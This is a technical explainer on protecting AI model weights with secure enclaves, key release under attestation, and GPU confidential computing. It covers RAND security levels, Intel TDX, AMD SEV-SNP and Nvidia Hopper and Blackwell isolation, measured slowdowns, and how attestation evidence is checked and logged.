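# Secure enclaves for decrypting AI model weights and recording their use

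## Why a model's weights are decrypted only inside an enclave

The weights of an AI model are the numbers it learns in training. A large model has many billions of them, and anyone with a copy and enough computing power can run the model. Developers therefore encrypt weights in storage and on the way to a data centre. Running the model to answer a request, called inference, removes that protection, because processors need the unencrypted weights to multiply the user's input by them in each layer.

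A secure enclave, or trusted execution environment (TEE), is a part of a computer that the hardware isolates from the rest of the machine and from its administrators. A developer can have the decryption key released only to an enclave that has proved what software it is running. On that server, the readable weights then exist only inside the enclave, and each release of the key creates a log entry. Security teams and auditors can use these entries as evidence of where the model ran and on what software.

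### What ordinary encryption leaves open

On an ordinary server, many people could copy the weights during inference. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) lists the possible routes as the hypervisor (the software that divides one physical machine into several virtual ones), the host operating system, another tenant of the same hardware, and physical access. An intruder who steals an administrator's account has the same access as the administrator. *CloakLM* (2026), a proposal for scrambling the layout of GPU memory, explains that the weights are then easy to find because common serving software keeps them in large contiguous blocks of memory, leaves them there, and reads them repeatedly in a predictable order.

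Someone who steals a model's weights gets the result of expensive training and can run the model cheaply. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the American research institute RAND, cites training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, and puts the cost of running a model at under half a cent per thousand tokens (word fragments). The thief also needs the architecture, the plan for how the weights fit together, but the structure of the weights may reveal it. After that, no usage policy or monitoring applies. RAND counts at least one case, arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked permanently, and cites press reports on a Meta model in 2023 and a Mistral model in early 2024.

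Model weights are easier to secure than training techniques because weights are a file. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) observes that training techniques are found in source code, documents and people's heads, and that someone can reveal some of them in a brief conversation.

In principle, the weights could stay encrypted throughout, because homomorphic encryption techniques let a computer calculate on encrypted numbers and get an encrypted answer. *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a design paper by the security company Pattern Labs and the AI developer Anthropic, rejects this option in a footnote, on the grounds that the techniques are not mature enough for the scale and speed that AI inference needs. The footnote gives no figures, but homomorphic encryption would have to compete with enclaves, which can cause little slowdown. Asad and Grunseid tested enclave protection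 on a server with eight Nvidia B200 GPUs (the chips that do the arithmetic). They lost only 1 to 3% of throughput when they configured the software well, and 30 to 40% when they left it as shipped. Both work for a vendor, Confidential.ai, and they measured the slowdown but assumed that the protection was secure.

### Three parties who do not trust each other

Pattern Labs and Anthropic distinguish three parties. The model owner, usually the organisation that trained the model, wants to keep the weights and architecture secret from the other two. The data owner, who sends the requests, wants the same for the inputs and outputs. The service provider, which runs the machines as a cloud company or on the customer's premises, has no secret of its own in the computation. It wants to host the model while assuring the other two that it cannot read their secrets.

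Each party treats the others as possible attackers. The design assumes that an adversary controls everything outside the enclave, including the host machine, the network and the storage that holds the encrypted file. Designers should therefore plan for theft of that file. Theft matters even though the file is encrypted, because a thief can keep it until the key leaks or someone breaks the cipher.

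Hiding the model and hiding users' data are separate tasks, and a system may do only one. A provider can decrypt users' prompts when they arrive and pass them to an enclave that protects only the weights. This keeps the developer's weights secret but lets the provider read the prompts. In a stricter design, prompts stay encrypted until they reach the enclave. If the developer may not read the prompts either, its log of how customers used the model cannot include what the prompts said.

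### Enclaves, keys and attestation

Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe an enclave as having three properties. Even the operating system's kernel cannot access its memory, debugging tools such as breakpoints and traces do not work inside it, and it can produce signed proof of the code it runs. RAND's *Confidential Computing, Secure Enclaves, and Attestation* explains that the first property relies on hardware that encrypts data before they go into memory and decrypts them only when a computation needs them. The industry calls this approach "confidential computing". An enclave can hold one program or a whole virtual machine. Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP support the second kind, which is usually called a confidential virtual machine. Here, "enclave" refers to both kinds.

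A key management service (KMS) holds keys and uses them for callers who satisfy a policy. A good KMS never hands over its own keys, so access depends on having permission under the policy rather than on knowing the key. An organisation can log and withdraw that permission.

A hardware security module (HSM) is a tamper-resistant device that stores keys and does the cryptography internally, so the keys never leave it in readable form. Many key management services keep their most important keys in an HSM.

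Envelope encryption uses two keys. A data key encrypts the weights, and a wrapping key, which stays in the key management service (KMS), encrypts the data key. This is practical for a file of terabytes because the KMS only has to encrypt and decrypt a 256-bit (32-byte) data key, and the developer can change the wrapping key without re-encrypting the weights.

Attestation is a signed statement of what an enclave is running. As the enclave starts, the platform computes a cryptographic hash of the software and settings it loads, called a measurement, and signs it with a key rooted in the hardware. A verifier compares the measurement with a reference value that somebody approved beforehand. (In AI governance the same word can also mean assurances about a model's fairness or performance, a different matter.)

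### What RAND's security levels ask for

How much of this protection a developer needs depends on who might try to steal the weights. After interviewing 32 experts, RAND defined five security levels, each by the type of attacker it should stop. Each level includes the measures of the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Some of the measures for weights, keys and logs |
|---|---|---|
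| SL1 | Amateurs and untargeted mass attacks | Best-effort encryption; a log of which account reached the weights and when |
| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic attempts | 256-bit encryption; keys in a KMS; a log that accepts new entries but no edits |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | A few central storage sites; interfaces that make copying hard |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state-sponsored groups | Confidential computing; hardware limits on output; hardware protection for the logs |
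| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | A fully isolated network, or HSM-like devices that hold the weights themselves |

SL4 is the first security level that includes enclaves, and they must meet three conditions. The enclave must withstand physical attack. The key that encrypts the weights must be generated inside the enclave and never leave it. The enclave must run only code that has been specified in advance, audited and signed, and that code must output only the model's responses.

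Commercial hardware does not meet the first condition. RAND noted in 2024 that confidential computing on GPUs lacked protection against physical attack and was not ready for production, though its experts agreed overwhelmingly that it mattered. The B200 measurements show that the technology has since become usable, but Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) report in *SL5 Standard for AI Security* that commercial threat models still exclude physical attacks, and that memory isolation on Nvidia's Blackwell chips depends on an enclave on the adjacent CPU. Their draft standard aims to give AI laboratories the option of reaching SL5 by 2028 or 2029. Its "Weight Enclaves" are isolated network zones inside a single building, not enclaves in the sense used here. In *Security*, an undated talk on the FAR.AI website, the speaker guessed that most leading laboratories were finishing SL2 and moving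 into SL3, with perhaps a few starting on SL4.

Pattern Labs and Anthropic read the second condition as effectively requiring the KMS itself to run inside the enclave, yet their own reference design puts it outside. The arrangement in which key releases serve as evidence also puts it outside, so on a strict reading that arrangement falls short of SL4. But running the KMS inside an enclave has drawbacks. Some virtual-machine enclaves have no persistent storage, so a KMS inside one may have to run permanently and keep its keys in memory. The developer would also lose a record made outside the host, because a KMS it runs elsewhere can record a key release while relying on the host only for the connection. For a developer that wants evidence as well as secrecy, the external KMS seems a defensible choice, as long as it isn't described as SL4.

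Meeting the third condition mostly takes effort. Auditing is easier when the program is small, and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* (2025) describes such a design. A small trusted loader decrypts the weights and controls the accelerator. The rest of the inference server, which engineers change often, stays outside and has no access to the decrypted weights. The loader accepts only programs signed by a build server that enforces review by several engineers. But Anthropic also said that it would rely on its computing providers for physical and hypervisor security for now, because the means of sharing encrypted host memory with an accelerator were not yet well established. It presented the design as early research and did not promise a product.

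### Five questions about one key release

Access provenance is evidence of which software had access to which model, on which machine, for whom, and when.

The SL1 log in the table covers the last two questions, but gives only an account name for the fourth. An attested key release can also identify the software and the machine, backed by a hardware signature instead of just an administrator's word. The first question, which model was decrypted, is easy to get wrong. Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend a generic loader that can serve many models, so measuring the loader identifies the software but not the model. The key has to link the record to a particular model, and that link is reliable only if the developer consistently gives each model its own key.

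This example follows a model with one trillion parameters from encrypted file to logged use. At two bytes per parameter, its weights take up 2 TB. That size is plausible, since Pattern Labs and Anthropic put the largest models of 2025 at hundreds of billions to a few trillion parameters. The model runs on one server with eight GPUs, in a data centre that the developer does not control. Each GPU has to hold 250 GB of weights plus some working data. A B200 has 183 GB of usable memory, so this server needs GPUs with more. The server starts once, runs for 30 days and answers two requests a second, or about 5.2 million requests in total.

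1. The developer encrypts the 2 TB with a new data key, wraps that key under a wrapping key in its KMS, and uploads the encrypted file and the wrapped key to ordinary cloud storage. It must also deal with the unencrypted original, by destroying it or by guarding it just as closely. A forgotten backup would defeat everything that follows.

2. The developer and the provider audit the source code of the loader and build it. The loader contains no secrets, so both can read all of it. The developer enters the measurement of the finished build into the key-release policy as the reference value.

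3. On the first day the host operator starts the confidential virtual machine, and the platform measures what it loads. The loader fetches the encrypted weights through the host, which sees only ciphertext.

4. The loader sends its attestation to the KMS, where a verifier checks it against the reference value. If the two match, the KMS unwraps the data key and returns it under a temporary key that only this enclave holds. The KMS writes a release record. Had it refused, it would have recorded the refusal.

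5. The loader decrypts the weights and passes them to the GPUs over an encrypted link. Asad and Grunseid measured about 10 GB a second for such transfers to one B200. At that speed, with all eight GPUs loading in parallel, this leg takes some 25 seconds. The weights then stay in use inside the protected boundary for the rest of the month.

6. The requests come in. For each one the software in the enclave can write a use record, with the time and the customer's account, for example, and send it to the system where the developer's security team collects its logs. Without a restart the loader has no reason to ask for the key again, so the KMS ends the month with one release record, dated the first day, and any account of the 5.2 million requests after it has to come from the use records.

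## How CPUs and GPUs isolate a running model

On the example server, the 2 TB of weights move from storage into CPU memory, then across a link into GPU memory. The host operator controls the machine, so the hardware has to block the operator's access to the weights at each stage.

### From storage into CPU memory

*Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2025) explains how data enter a confidential virtual machine. Disks and network cards normally write straight into memory, but the CPU blocks them from accessing an enclave's private memory. The host therefore puts the encrypted file in memory it shares with the enclave. The loader copies the file into private memory and decrypts it there.

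From then on, the machine holds readable weights. A hypervisor that tries to read the enclave's memory gets ciphertext or nothing. The processor encrypts memory with a temporary key for each virtual machine, so a technician probing the memory bus also records ciphertext.

The loader can decrypt the weights piece by piece instead of holding all 2 TB at once, which may save a lot of memory. Nvidia (2025) warns in its operations guide that, with older versions of the virtualisation program QEMU, the host needs twice as much memory as it gives to its virtual machines, so an enclave with 2 TB of CPU memory would need a 4 TB host.

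### Four kinds of CPU enclave

Intel introduced SGX in 2015 to protect a single process. The operating system stays outside the enclave, which leaves little code to audit, but developers usually have to adapt their programs. SGX also has no protected path to a GPU, and Nvidia's confidential mode works only with enclaves that hold a virtual machine. A model can still run in SGX on the CPU alone. *Confidential LLM Inference* (Chrapek, 2025) tests Llama 2 models of 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters inside SGX and TDX, and argues that CPU enclaves can be cheaper or more secure than GPU ones. CPU enclaves are unlikely to have either advantage for a model with a trillion parameters.

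Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP protect a whole virtual machine, so existing software runs almost unchanged. But the developer has to trust the operating system inside the virtual machine as well as the loader. Intel puts a small signed program, the TDX module, between the hypervisor and the enclave. AMD uses firmware on a separate security processor and a table that records which virtual machine owns each page of memory. With either design, the host operator can still switch off the enclave.

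AWS Nitro Enclaves move processor cores and memory from a customer's virtual machine to a second, isolated one, called an enclave. The enclave has no disk or network connection, only a local channel to the original virtual machine. AWS's own hypervisor and add-on cards enforce this separation, so it keeps out the customer's administrators but requires trusting AWS. Pattern Labs and Anthropic note that AWS designed the Nitro System to give its operators no access, promises this in its service terms, and has had a third party verify it. They add that outsiders can have difficulty checking such controls themselves.

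| Design | What it isolates | Is CPU memory encrypted? | Who must be trusted | Can it use GPUs? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intel SGX | One process | Yes | Intel; the program in the enclave | Not with Nvidia's confidential mode |
| Intel TDX | A virtual machine | Yes, with a key for each one | Intel; all software in the virtual machine | Yes, in confidential mode |
| AMD SEV-SNP | A virtual machine | Yes, with a key for each one | AMD; all software in the virtual machine | Yes, in confidential mode |
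| AWS Nitro Enclaves | A virtual machine split off from the customer's own | On newer processors, but this does not shut out AWS's hypervisor | AWS; all software in the enclave | No |

The developer in the example distrusts the host operator and needs GPUs, which leaves TDX and SEV-SNP.

### What memory encryption leaves out

TDX, SEV-SNP and the server version of SGX encrypt memory with AES-XTS or a close relative of it. AES is a standard cipher that works on blocks of 16 bytes. XTS mixes each block with a value computed from its address:

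C = E(P ⊕ T) ⊕ T

Here P is the data, E is AES encryption under a secret key, T is the value computed from the address and a secret key, C is the ciphertext, and ⊕ combines two strings bit by bit. The same data therefore give different ciphertexts at different addresses. But the formula contains no counter or random number, so the same data at the same address always give the same ciphertext until the key changes.

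Someone watching the memory bus can tell when a value changes and when it changes back, and researchers have used this weakness to extract keys. Small values that programs rewrite often, such as the variables in a cryptographic calculation, are more exposed than the weights, which do not change after the loader writes them.

AES-XTS also does not verify that data are genuine or up to date. In a replay attack, someone with equipment on the memory bus can record ciphertext and put it back later, and the processor will decrypt it to the old data.

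Early SGX chips prevented attackers from replaying old copies of memory by keeping a counter and a checksum for each 64-byte line. Every write raised the counter, so an old copy no longer matched. An attacker might have restored the old counter as well, so the chips arranged the counters in a tree, used each level to check the one below, and kept the top of the tree inside the processor.

The tree took up memory, and a single read could require several more to check a branch. The first chips set aside 128 MB for SGX, of which programs could use about 94 MB. The weights in the example are more than 20,000 times larger. When Intel brought SGX to its mainstream server processors in 2021, it dropped the tree and raised the limit to as much as 512 GB per processor. TDX can add a short checksum to each line, and AMD's table stops the hypervisor from overwriting an enclave's pages, but neither detects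 a replay by someone with hardware on the memory bus. The chipmakers excluded that attacker from their threat models and gave cloud customers enclaves big enough for ordinary workloads. This was a reasonable trade for a provider that guards its own building, but it poorly serves a developer who suspects the people inside.

### Across the link to the GPU

Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe two approaches to bringing an accelerator, such as a GPU, inside the protected boundary. In one, called native support, the accelerator has its own isolation, encryption and attestation. Ideally, only the accelerator could obtain the key to the weights, and the CPU would need no enclave because it would pass along ciphertext it could not read. In Nvidia's design, an enclave on the CPU still decrypts the weights, encrypts them again for the GPU, and sends them across. The weights are readable in both the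 CPU enclave and the GPU, and Gu and colleagues point out that anyone who breaks into the CPU enclave also undermines the protection on the GPU.

The other approach, bridging, attaches an accelerator without such features to a CPU enclave. The CPU or hypervisor lets only the enclave use the connection, or the designers treat the whole virtual machine, including the accelerator, as the enclave. Bridging works with many more chips, but the weights cross the connection unencrypted, and Pattern Labs and Anthropic call the approach "not airtight". In the example, a host operator with a bus analyser could record all 2 TB during loading. Bridging makes sense if the developer trusts the provider's physical security and hypervisor, as Anthropic proposed to do for now. Otherwise, native support is better.

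Nvidia first offered native support for confidential computing on its Hopper chips, which include the H100. The company burns a unique private key into each GPU during manufacture. When the GPU starts, unchangeable code on the chip checks Nvidia's signature on the first piece of firmware, which checks the next, and so on. The GPU can then give the enclave signed evidence of its identity and firmware, and the two set up session keys without exposing them to the host.

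The weights cross in four steps:

1. The enclave encrypts a piece of the weights with a session key.
2. It puts the result in a staging buffer, a stretch of ordinary memory that the enclave, the GPU and the host can all read.
3. One of the GPU's copy engines fetches the ciphertext over PCIe, the standard connection between a CPU and its devices.
4. The copy engine checks the data for tampering, decrypts them, and writes them into a protected region of GPU memory.

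This link has the safeguards that CPU memory lacks. Nvidia's white paper *Confidential Compute on NVIDIA Hopper H100* (Nertney, 2023) explains that the link uses AES-GCM, which gives each message a checksum and a different number, so identical messages produce different ciphertexts. Both ends keep their own count, so the GPU rejects a message that an attacker has recorded and sent again.

Outsiders can check only part of this. Gu and colleagues intercepted the traffic between an H100 and its enclave and found that the command channel encrypts the contents of each command but leaves most of the surrounding data readable. A hostile host could see which calls the driver was making, and might reorder or repeat some of them. The time a transfer took also hinted at its size. None of these findings, which they reported to Nvidia, exposed a model's weights. However, the weights travel through Nvidia's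 closed-source CUDA software, and Gu and colleagues list the security of that path as unknown.

There is indirect evidence that Nvidia encrypts bulk data there. Asad and Grunseid copied 8.25 GiB out of a GPU and counted 17,505 calls to the CPU's decryption function, covering 8.44 GiB. That fits Nvidia's description, though it is not an audit.

In future, the GPU may be able to read the enclave's private memory directly over an encrypted PCIe link, without staging buffers. Gu and colleagues report that Linux gained initial support for this in February 2026. However, the release notes for Nvidia's driver 590 still list staging buffers as the only method on Hopper and its successor, Blackwell.

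### In GPU memory and between GPUs

Once the weights reach the GPUs, they stay readable for the rest of the month. Nertney says that the H100 does not encrypt its memory. Nvidia considers this memory safe from common physical attacks because the memory chips are in the same package as the processor, where ordinary probes do not reach. An attacker would have to open the package, which Gu and colleagues note would probably destroy the chip. Intel and AMD encrypt CPU memory because it sits in separate modules on the board.

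In confidential mode, the H100 protects its memory with a firewall that stops the host from reading the protected region, which takes up most of the GPU's memory. The firewall also blocks the host from reading most of the GPU's control registers. Gu and colleagues tested it by reading every address in the 16 MB window through which a host normally accesses those registers. They found that 99.78% of the reads returned zero, but 1,042 addresses still returned values, and Nvidia has not published what most of the registers do. Once a compute engine on the GPU has used protected memory, it can no longer reach unprotected memory, so it cannot copy the weights to a place where the host could read them.

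Debugging tools would offer a way around the firewall, so confidential mode disables the H100's hardware debugging port and its performance counters, which might reveal what a program is doing. It also limits the server's remote-management controller to basic information about the card's health. Nertney describes a separate developer mode that keeps the encryption but turns the counters back on. A developer should check that no GPU is in that mode before releasing the key to a valuable model.

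It is less clear whether Blackwell encrypts its memory. Asad and Grunseid write in their introduction that it does, but they tested only speed. Nvidia's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won't Slow You Down* (2026) mentions encrypting data that moves between CPU and GPU or between GPUs, but not data in GPU memory. Until Nvidia documents memory encryption, it is safer to assume that Blackwell only blocks access to its memory, as Hopper does.

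The eight GPUs in the example also exchange intermediate results over NVLink, Nvidia's fast connection between GPUs, because each holds only part of the model. The weights mostly stay where they are, so a tap on NVLink would mainly expose data derived from users' requests. In principle, though, someone who recorded enough of a layer's inputs and outputs could estimate its weights.

Nvidia's statements about NVLink on Hopper conflict. Nertney wrote in 2023 that Hopper GPUs would encrypt NVLink transfers, but warned that early releases might not support everything the paper described. Gu and colleagues, citing a 2025 Nvidia presentation, report that the multi-GPU mode Nvidia released for Hopper leaves NVLink unencrypted to keep transfers fast. Blackwell encrypts NVLink, and Nvidia supports this for up to eight GPUs, which is enough for the example. In January 2026 Nvidia announced that Rubin,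 the generation after Blackwell, would extend confidential computing to a rack of 72 GPUs and the CPUs that serve them.

Nvidia's reference architecture for confidential containers requires every GPU on a host to be in confidential mode, and an enclave that uses several GPUs must have all of the host's GPUs. In the example, the enclave therefore takes the whole server, and a single key release covers all eight GPUs. A model too big for one server is harder to protect because confidential mode blocks the usual direct route between a GPU and a network card. Data for another server must instead pass through both CPUs, which is slower.

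### What the protection costs in speed

Confidential mode hardly slows the arithmetic, because the GPU works on unencrypted numbers in its own memory. Asad and Grunseid traced the slowdown from confidential mode to two kinds of communication.

To run a model, the CPU sends the GPU a stream of small jobs. Confidential mode raised the time needed to submit each job from 3.5 to 15.7 microseconds. vLLM, a widely used serving program, submits about 185 jobs for each step of text generation, so the extra time adds up to roughly 2.2 milliseconds per step. When a model with nine billion parameters served eight requests together, each step took 4.5 milliseconds without confidential mode and 6.8 with it. Software can remove most of this delay by bundling many jobs into one submission. The delay also matters less when the server handles many requests together, because they share it.

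The other slowdown comes from encrypting NVLink, which reduced its bandwidth by 10 to 18% in most of the tests. Software cannot remove this loss, but operators can divide a model in ways that need less traffic between GPUs. The GPUs exchange the most data while processing a prompt, so the loss is greatest when a server spends much of its time on prompts and generates only short answers.

Nvidia advertises up to 98% of normal speed. It tested Qwen3.5-397B, a model with 397 billion parameters, on a B300 server under TDX, with patches to the serving software. Across 14 combinations of prompt length and load, throughput fell by 1.0% to 7.5%, and only two combinations reached the advertised 98%. Nvidia says it also measured the wait for the first token but gives no figures for it.

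Asad and Grunseid ran the same model on eight B200s. With 32 requests at a time and prompts of about 8,000 tokens, they lost 8.3%, compared with Nvidia's 1.0%. The results don't necessarily conflict, because Asad and Grunseid asked for answers a quarter as long as Nvidia's and switched off two optimisations. With prompts of 32,000 tokens, their loss fell to 1.9%.

Results on older chips are worse. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX*, by Wang, Waqas and Smith (2026) of Mozilla-owned Anonym, reports tests of two smaller models on a single H100 in Google's cloud. Protection reduced throughput by 15.0% for one model and 17.5% for the other. (The paper gives 17.7% and 21.1% because it divides the loss by the lower, protected speed.) The first token took 22% and 28% longer to arrive.

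| Test | Model | Hardware | Load | Throughput lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia, 2026 | Qwen3.5-397B | B300 server, TDX | 1,024-token prompts and answers; 4 to 256 requests at once | 2.0–7.5% |
| Nvidia, 2026 | Qwen3.5-397B | B300 server, TDX | 8,192-token prompts, 1,024-token answers; 4 to 256 at once | 1.0–3.6% |
| Asad and Grunseid, 2026 | MiniMax-M2.7 (229 billion parameters) | Eight B200s, TDX | 1,024-token prompts, 2,048-token answers; 32 at once | 2.8–3.6% |
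| Asad and Grunseid, 2026 | MiniMax-M2.7 | Eight B200s, TDX | 1,024-token prompts, 256-token answers; 32 at once | 14.4% |
| Wang and colleagues, 2026 | Mistral-7B | One H100, TDX | 10 requests a second | 15.0% |
| Wang and colleagues, 2026 | Qwen3-30B | One H100, TDX | 5 requests a second | 17.5% |

The age of the chip does not fully explain the H100 results, since Chrapek measured losses of only 4 to 8% on H100s. Those losses shrank as batches and prompts grew. *EnclaveX* (2026) found the same trend with an eight-billion-parameter Llama model on the later H200. Wang and colleagues did not profile their system, so the cause of their larger losses is uncertain. Untuned serving software is a likely candidate, since it reduced Asad and Grunseid's throughput by more than a third on a single, newer GPU.

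The slowdown near full load can also be much worse than the average loss. In tests by Wang and colleagues, the larger model's throughput stopped rising at 32 simultaneous requests with confidential mode on, compared with about 40 with it off. At 32 requests, the median wait for the first token was 20.8 seconds with confidential mode and 2.9 seconds without it. The researchers suggest keeping 15 to 25% of capacity in reserve on similar machines. For the example, a single-digit percentage loss seems a fair expectation if the operator tunes the software and answers are not very short, though none of these tests used a model with a trillion parameters.

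Start-up time is the biggest gap in the evidence. Asad and Grunseid left out the time for attestation and for starting the confidential virtual machine, and Nvidia published no start-up figures. The nearest result is from Martínez Ibarra and colleagues (2025), who, according to Wang and colleagues, found that swapping models was slower in confidential mode.

The 25-second loading time in the example is based on a transfer speed of 10 GB a second, which is close to the CPU's limit because it encrypts the traffic for each GPU on a single core. In another test, Asad and Grunseid measured 3.5 GB a second with protection and 51.6 without. At those speeds, loading 250 GB into each of the eight GPUs in parallel would take 71 seconds instead of five. Loading the GPUs one after another with protection would take almost ten minutes. Fetching the file could take longer than the parallel transfer, since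 2 TB needs at least 160 seconds on a network connection of 100 gigabits a second.

Ten minutes is only about 0.02% of a 30-day run, but the delay would matter for a service that changes models several times an hour. According to Nvidia's operations guide, the GPU's session keys disappear if its driver shuts down, and the GPU must then wipe its memory before it can start a new session. After an accidental restart, the loader would therefore have to send all 2 TB again. If it had discarded the data key after the first load, it would also have to request the key from the KMS again, and the log would contain two release records for the month instead of one.

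## How attestation shows what software is running

When the server in the example starts, it requests the data key from the developer's KMS. The KMS cannot inspect the server, so it has to rely on the attestation that comes with the request.

### Measuring each stage of the boot

A computer starts in stages. Firmware starts a bootloader or a kernel, and the kernel starts other programs. *RFC 9334* (Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues), a reference document of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), describes a chain in which each stage measures the next one before starting it. Malicious code cannot hide its own measurement if the earlier stage has already stored the measurement where later software cannot change it.

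CENSUS's *Challenging the Boundaries of Confidential Computing for AI* (2025), a security company's test of Intel TDX and Nvidia H100 GPUs on Google Cloud, lists the main fields to check in a TDX attestation:

| Field | Contents |
|---|---|
| MRSEAM | A hash of Intel's TDX module |
| MRTD | A hash of the virtual machine's initial memory, which usually holds its firmware |
| RTMR0 to RTMR3 | Four registers for what loads after that |
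| REPORTDATA | 64 bytes that software in the virtual machine can choose |

Software can add a measurement to one of the four RTMR registers but cannot set the register to a value of its choice. Each addition follows the same rule:

new value = H(old value || measurement)

H is a cryptographic hash function (SHA-384 on TDX), and || joins two strings. In a toy version with small numbers, the register starts at 0, and each new value is the remainder when 7 × old value + measurement is divided by 101. The machine loads a kernel (measurement 12), the loader (45) and a settings file (30). Someone then edits the loader slightly, which changes its measurement to 46.

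| After loading | Approved loader | Changed loader |
|---|---|---|
| Kernel | 12 | 12 |
| Loader | 28 | 29 |
| Settings file | 24 | 31 |

The final value differs even though the last file is the same. The value also depends on the order in which files are loaded. Loading the settings file before the approved loader would give 35.

An attacker could beat the toy rule by also altering the settings file until its measurement was 23, which would bring the register back to 24. With SHA-384, nobody knows a practical way to find an altered file that restores the register's value.

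The verifier cannot tell from the final value alone which file changed, so the machine also keeps an event log, a list of the individual measurements. The verifier repeats the calculation from this list and checks that the result matches the signed value.

### Getting a fresh signature

A host operator could save a valid attestation and send it again after replacing the software. To prevent this, the verifier begins with a nonce, a random number that it uses only once. On TDX the exchange then runs as follows:

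1. The loader creates a temporary pair of keys. It puts the nonce and a hash of the public key into REPORTDATA.
2. The TDX module combines REPORTDATA with the measurement registers in a report that only the same machine can check.
3. A quoting enclave, a small SGX program that runs outside the virtual machine, turns the report into a signed "quote" that outsiders can check.
4. The verifier follows the signature through the processor's certificate to Intel's root certificate. It also downloads Intel's revocation lists and information about the processor's patch level.
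5. The verifier checks the nonce, the public key, the registers and the debug setting.

The host operator carries the messages between the loader and the KMS, so it could also try to forward a genuine quote while asking the KMS to encrypt the data key with the operator's own public key. The hardware prevents this by signing the loader's public key, which lets the KMS encrypt the data key so that only the loader can read it.

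The patch level matters because a processor with flawed firmware can still produce a valid signature. Google Cloud's *Release notes* announced a vulnerability in Intel's TDX firmware on 11 August 2026. A verifier that checked only signatures and software hashes could have kept accepting unpatched machines.

These checks still require trusting Intel. CENSUS points out that Intel can derive the private key behind a processor's certificate, so it could sign a false quote that passes every check, though CENSUS considers this unlikely. A thief who extracted a signing key from the hardware could also sign a false quote that passes.

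A quote also describes only what the machine had measured when the quote was signed. If someone exploits a bug in the loader on day 12, the registers may not change. The developer could request a new quote every day, but each one would show only changes that the software had measured.

### Who checks the evidence

Birkholz and colleagues name the parties in attestation. The attester produces evidence about itself, the verifier evaluates it, and the relying party uses the verifier's result to make a decision. An endorser, usually the chipmaker, confirms that the hardware is genuine, and a reference value provider supplies the approved measurements. One of their use cases closely matches the example: a manufacturer releases the key to a machine-learning model after the customer's device passes attestation.

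Intel and Nvidia each run a verification service. Trustee is an open-source alternative from the Confidential Containers project, which Nvidia's *Attestation* describes as three cooperating services. The roles map onto them roughly as follows:

| Role | Intel Trust Authority | Nvidia Remote Attestation Service | Trustee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attester | A TDX virtual machine, with or without GPUs | An Nvidia GPU | A confidential virtual machine and its GPUs |
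| Verifier | Intel's service, which can pass GPU evidence to Nvidia | Nvidia's service | The Attestation Service |
| Reference value provider | Intel for its own firmware; the customer for its software | Nvidia's Reference Integrity Manifest service | The Reference Value Provider Service |
| Endorser | Intel | Nvidia | The chipmakers |
| Relying party | The developer's KMS | The KMS, or Intel's service on its behalf | The Key Broker Service, which also releases the secrets |

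The evidence can reach the verifier in two ways. In what the IETF calls the passport model, the loader obtains a signed token from the verifier and presents it to the relying party, here the KMS. Intel Trust Authority issues such tokens. In the background-check model, the loader sends its evidence to the relying party, which has the verifier check it. Trustee uses this model when its Key Broker Service, acting as the relying party, consults its Attestation Service.

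A developer can also check TDX quotes directly, using certificates that Intel publishes. CENSUS tried both this and Intel's service, and found that checking quotes directly took more work but did not require trusting another online service. With Intel's service, the developer still has to check the token's signature and compare its contents with the original quote. These checks matter in practice, as CENSUS found a bug in the token process during its tests and reported it to Intel.

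Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that verifiers are hard to write and that mistakes can create security holes. For a model as valuable as the one in the example, running an established open-source verifier on the developer's own machines seems a good compromise.

### One CPU enclave and eight GPUs

The example server contains a CPU enclave and eight GPUs, each with its own firmware and signing key. Birkholz and colleagues call such a machine a composite device. One part, the lead attester, collects evidence from the others and sends it to the verifier. Here the CPU enclave is the lead attester, because the GPU driver runs inside it.

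Intel (2026) describes how its service combines CPU and GPU attestation. Software in the enclave collects a TDX quote and a report from each GPU, with up to eight GPU reports in one request. Intel checks the quote, and Nvidia compares the GPU reports with its reference values. Intel then puts both results in one signed token.

The token has an overall pass or fail for the GPUs and separate results for each one. The separate results cover the GPU's firmware and driver versions, whether debugging is off, and whether Nvidia has revoked the GPU's certificate. The GPU certificates in Intel's sample token don't expire until the end of the year 9999, so a verifier that skips the revocation check would accept a compromised GPU indefinitely.

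If Nvidia's service is unavailable, Intel issues no token, and a long delay can make the nonce expire. A restart during an outage could therefore leave the example server without its key. Intel offers a local GPU verifier that doesn't send each report to Nvidia, but it still needs Nvidia's reference values and certificate status.

CENSUS explains that an H100 GPU signs a report containing hashes of its firmware and hardware settings, but this signed report does not establish that the driver in the CPU enclave is genuine. That driver helps set up the encrypted session with the GPU, so a malicious driver could interfere with the session even if the GPU reported only approved firmware. The CPU's measurements therefore have to cover the driver, or a measured kernel has to check the driver before loading it.

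The verifier also needs to know that the CPU and GPU reports come from the same machine. Otherwise the host operator could combine a genuine CPU quote with a GPU report from another machine, and the enclave could send the weights to a GPU that nobody had checked. Using one nonce for both reports shows that they are fresh, but not that the enclave is connected to the GPU that produced the report.

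Intel's combined check did not yet work on Google Cloud when CENSUS ran its tests, so CENSUS linked the CPU and GPU checks itself. The enclave created a certificate and included its hash in the CPU quote. The client then requested the GPU result over a connection that used the same certificate. This tied the GPU result to the attested enclave, although the client still relied on the enclave's software to query the same GPU that the enclave would use.

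In the example, the loader can check all eight GPUs before it asks for the data key. Nvidia provides a tool that can verify GPUs from inside the virtual machine. A GPU in confidential mode will not run workloads until software sets it to "ready", and passing attestation does not set that state automatically. If the developer has audited the loader and its measurement matches, the KMS can rely on it to check the GPUs and to use those same GPUs for the weights.

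### From a hash to software that deserves trust

A measurement identifies a program but does not show that the program is safe. A loader that copied the weights to the host would also have a valid measurement, and the hardware would sign it. Someone has to read the source code and confirm that the measured program was built from it.

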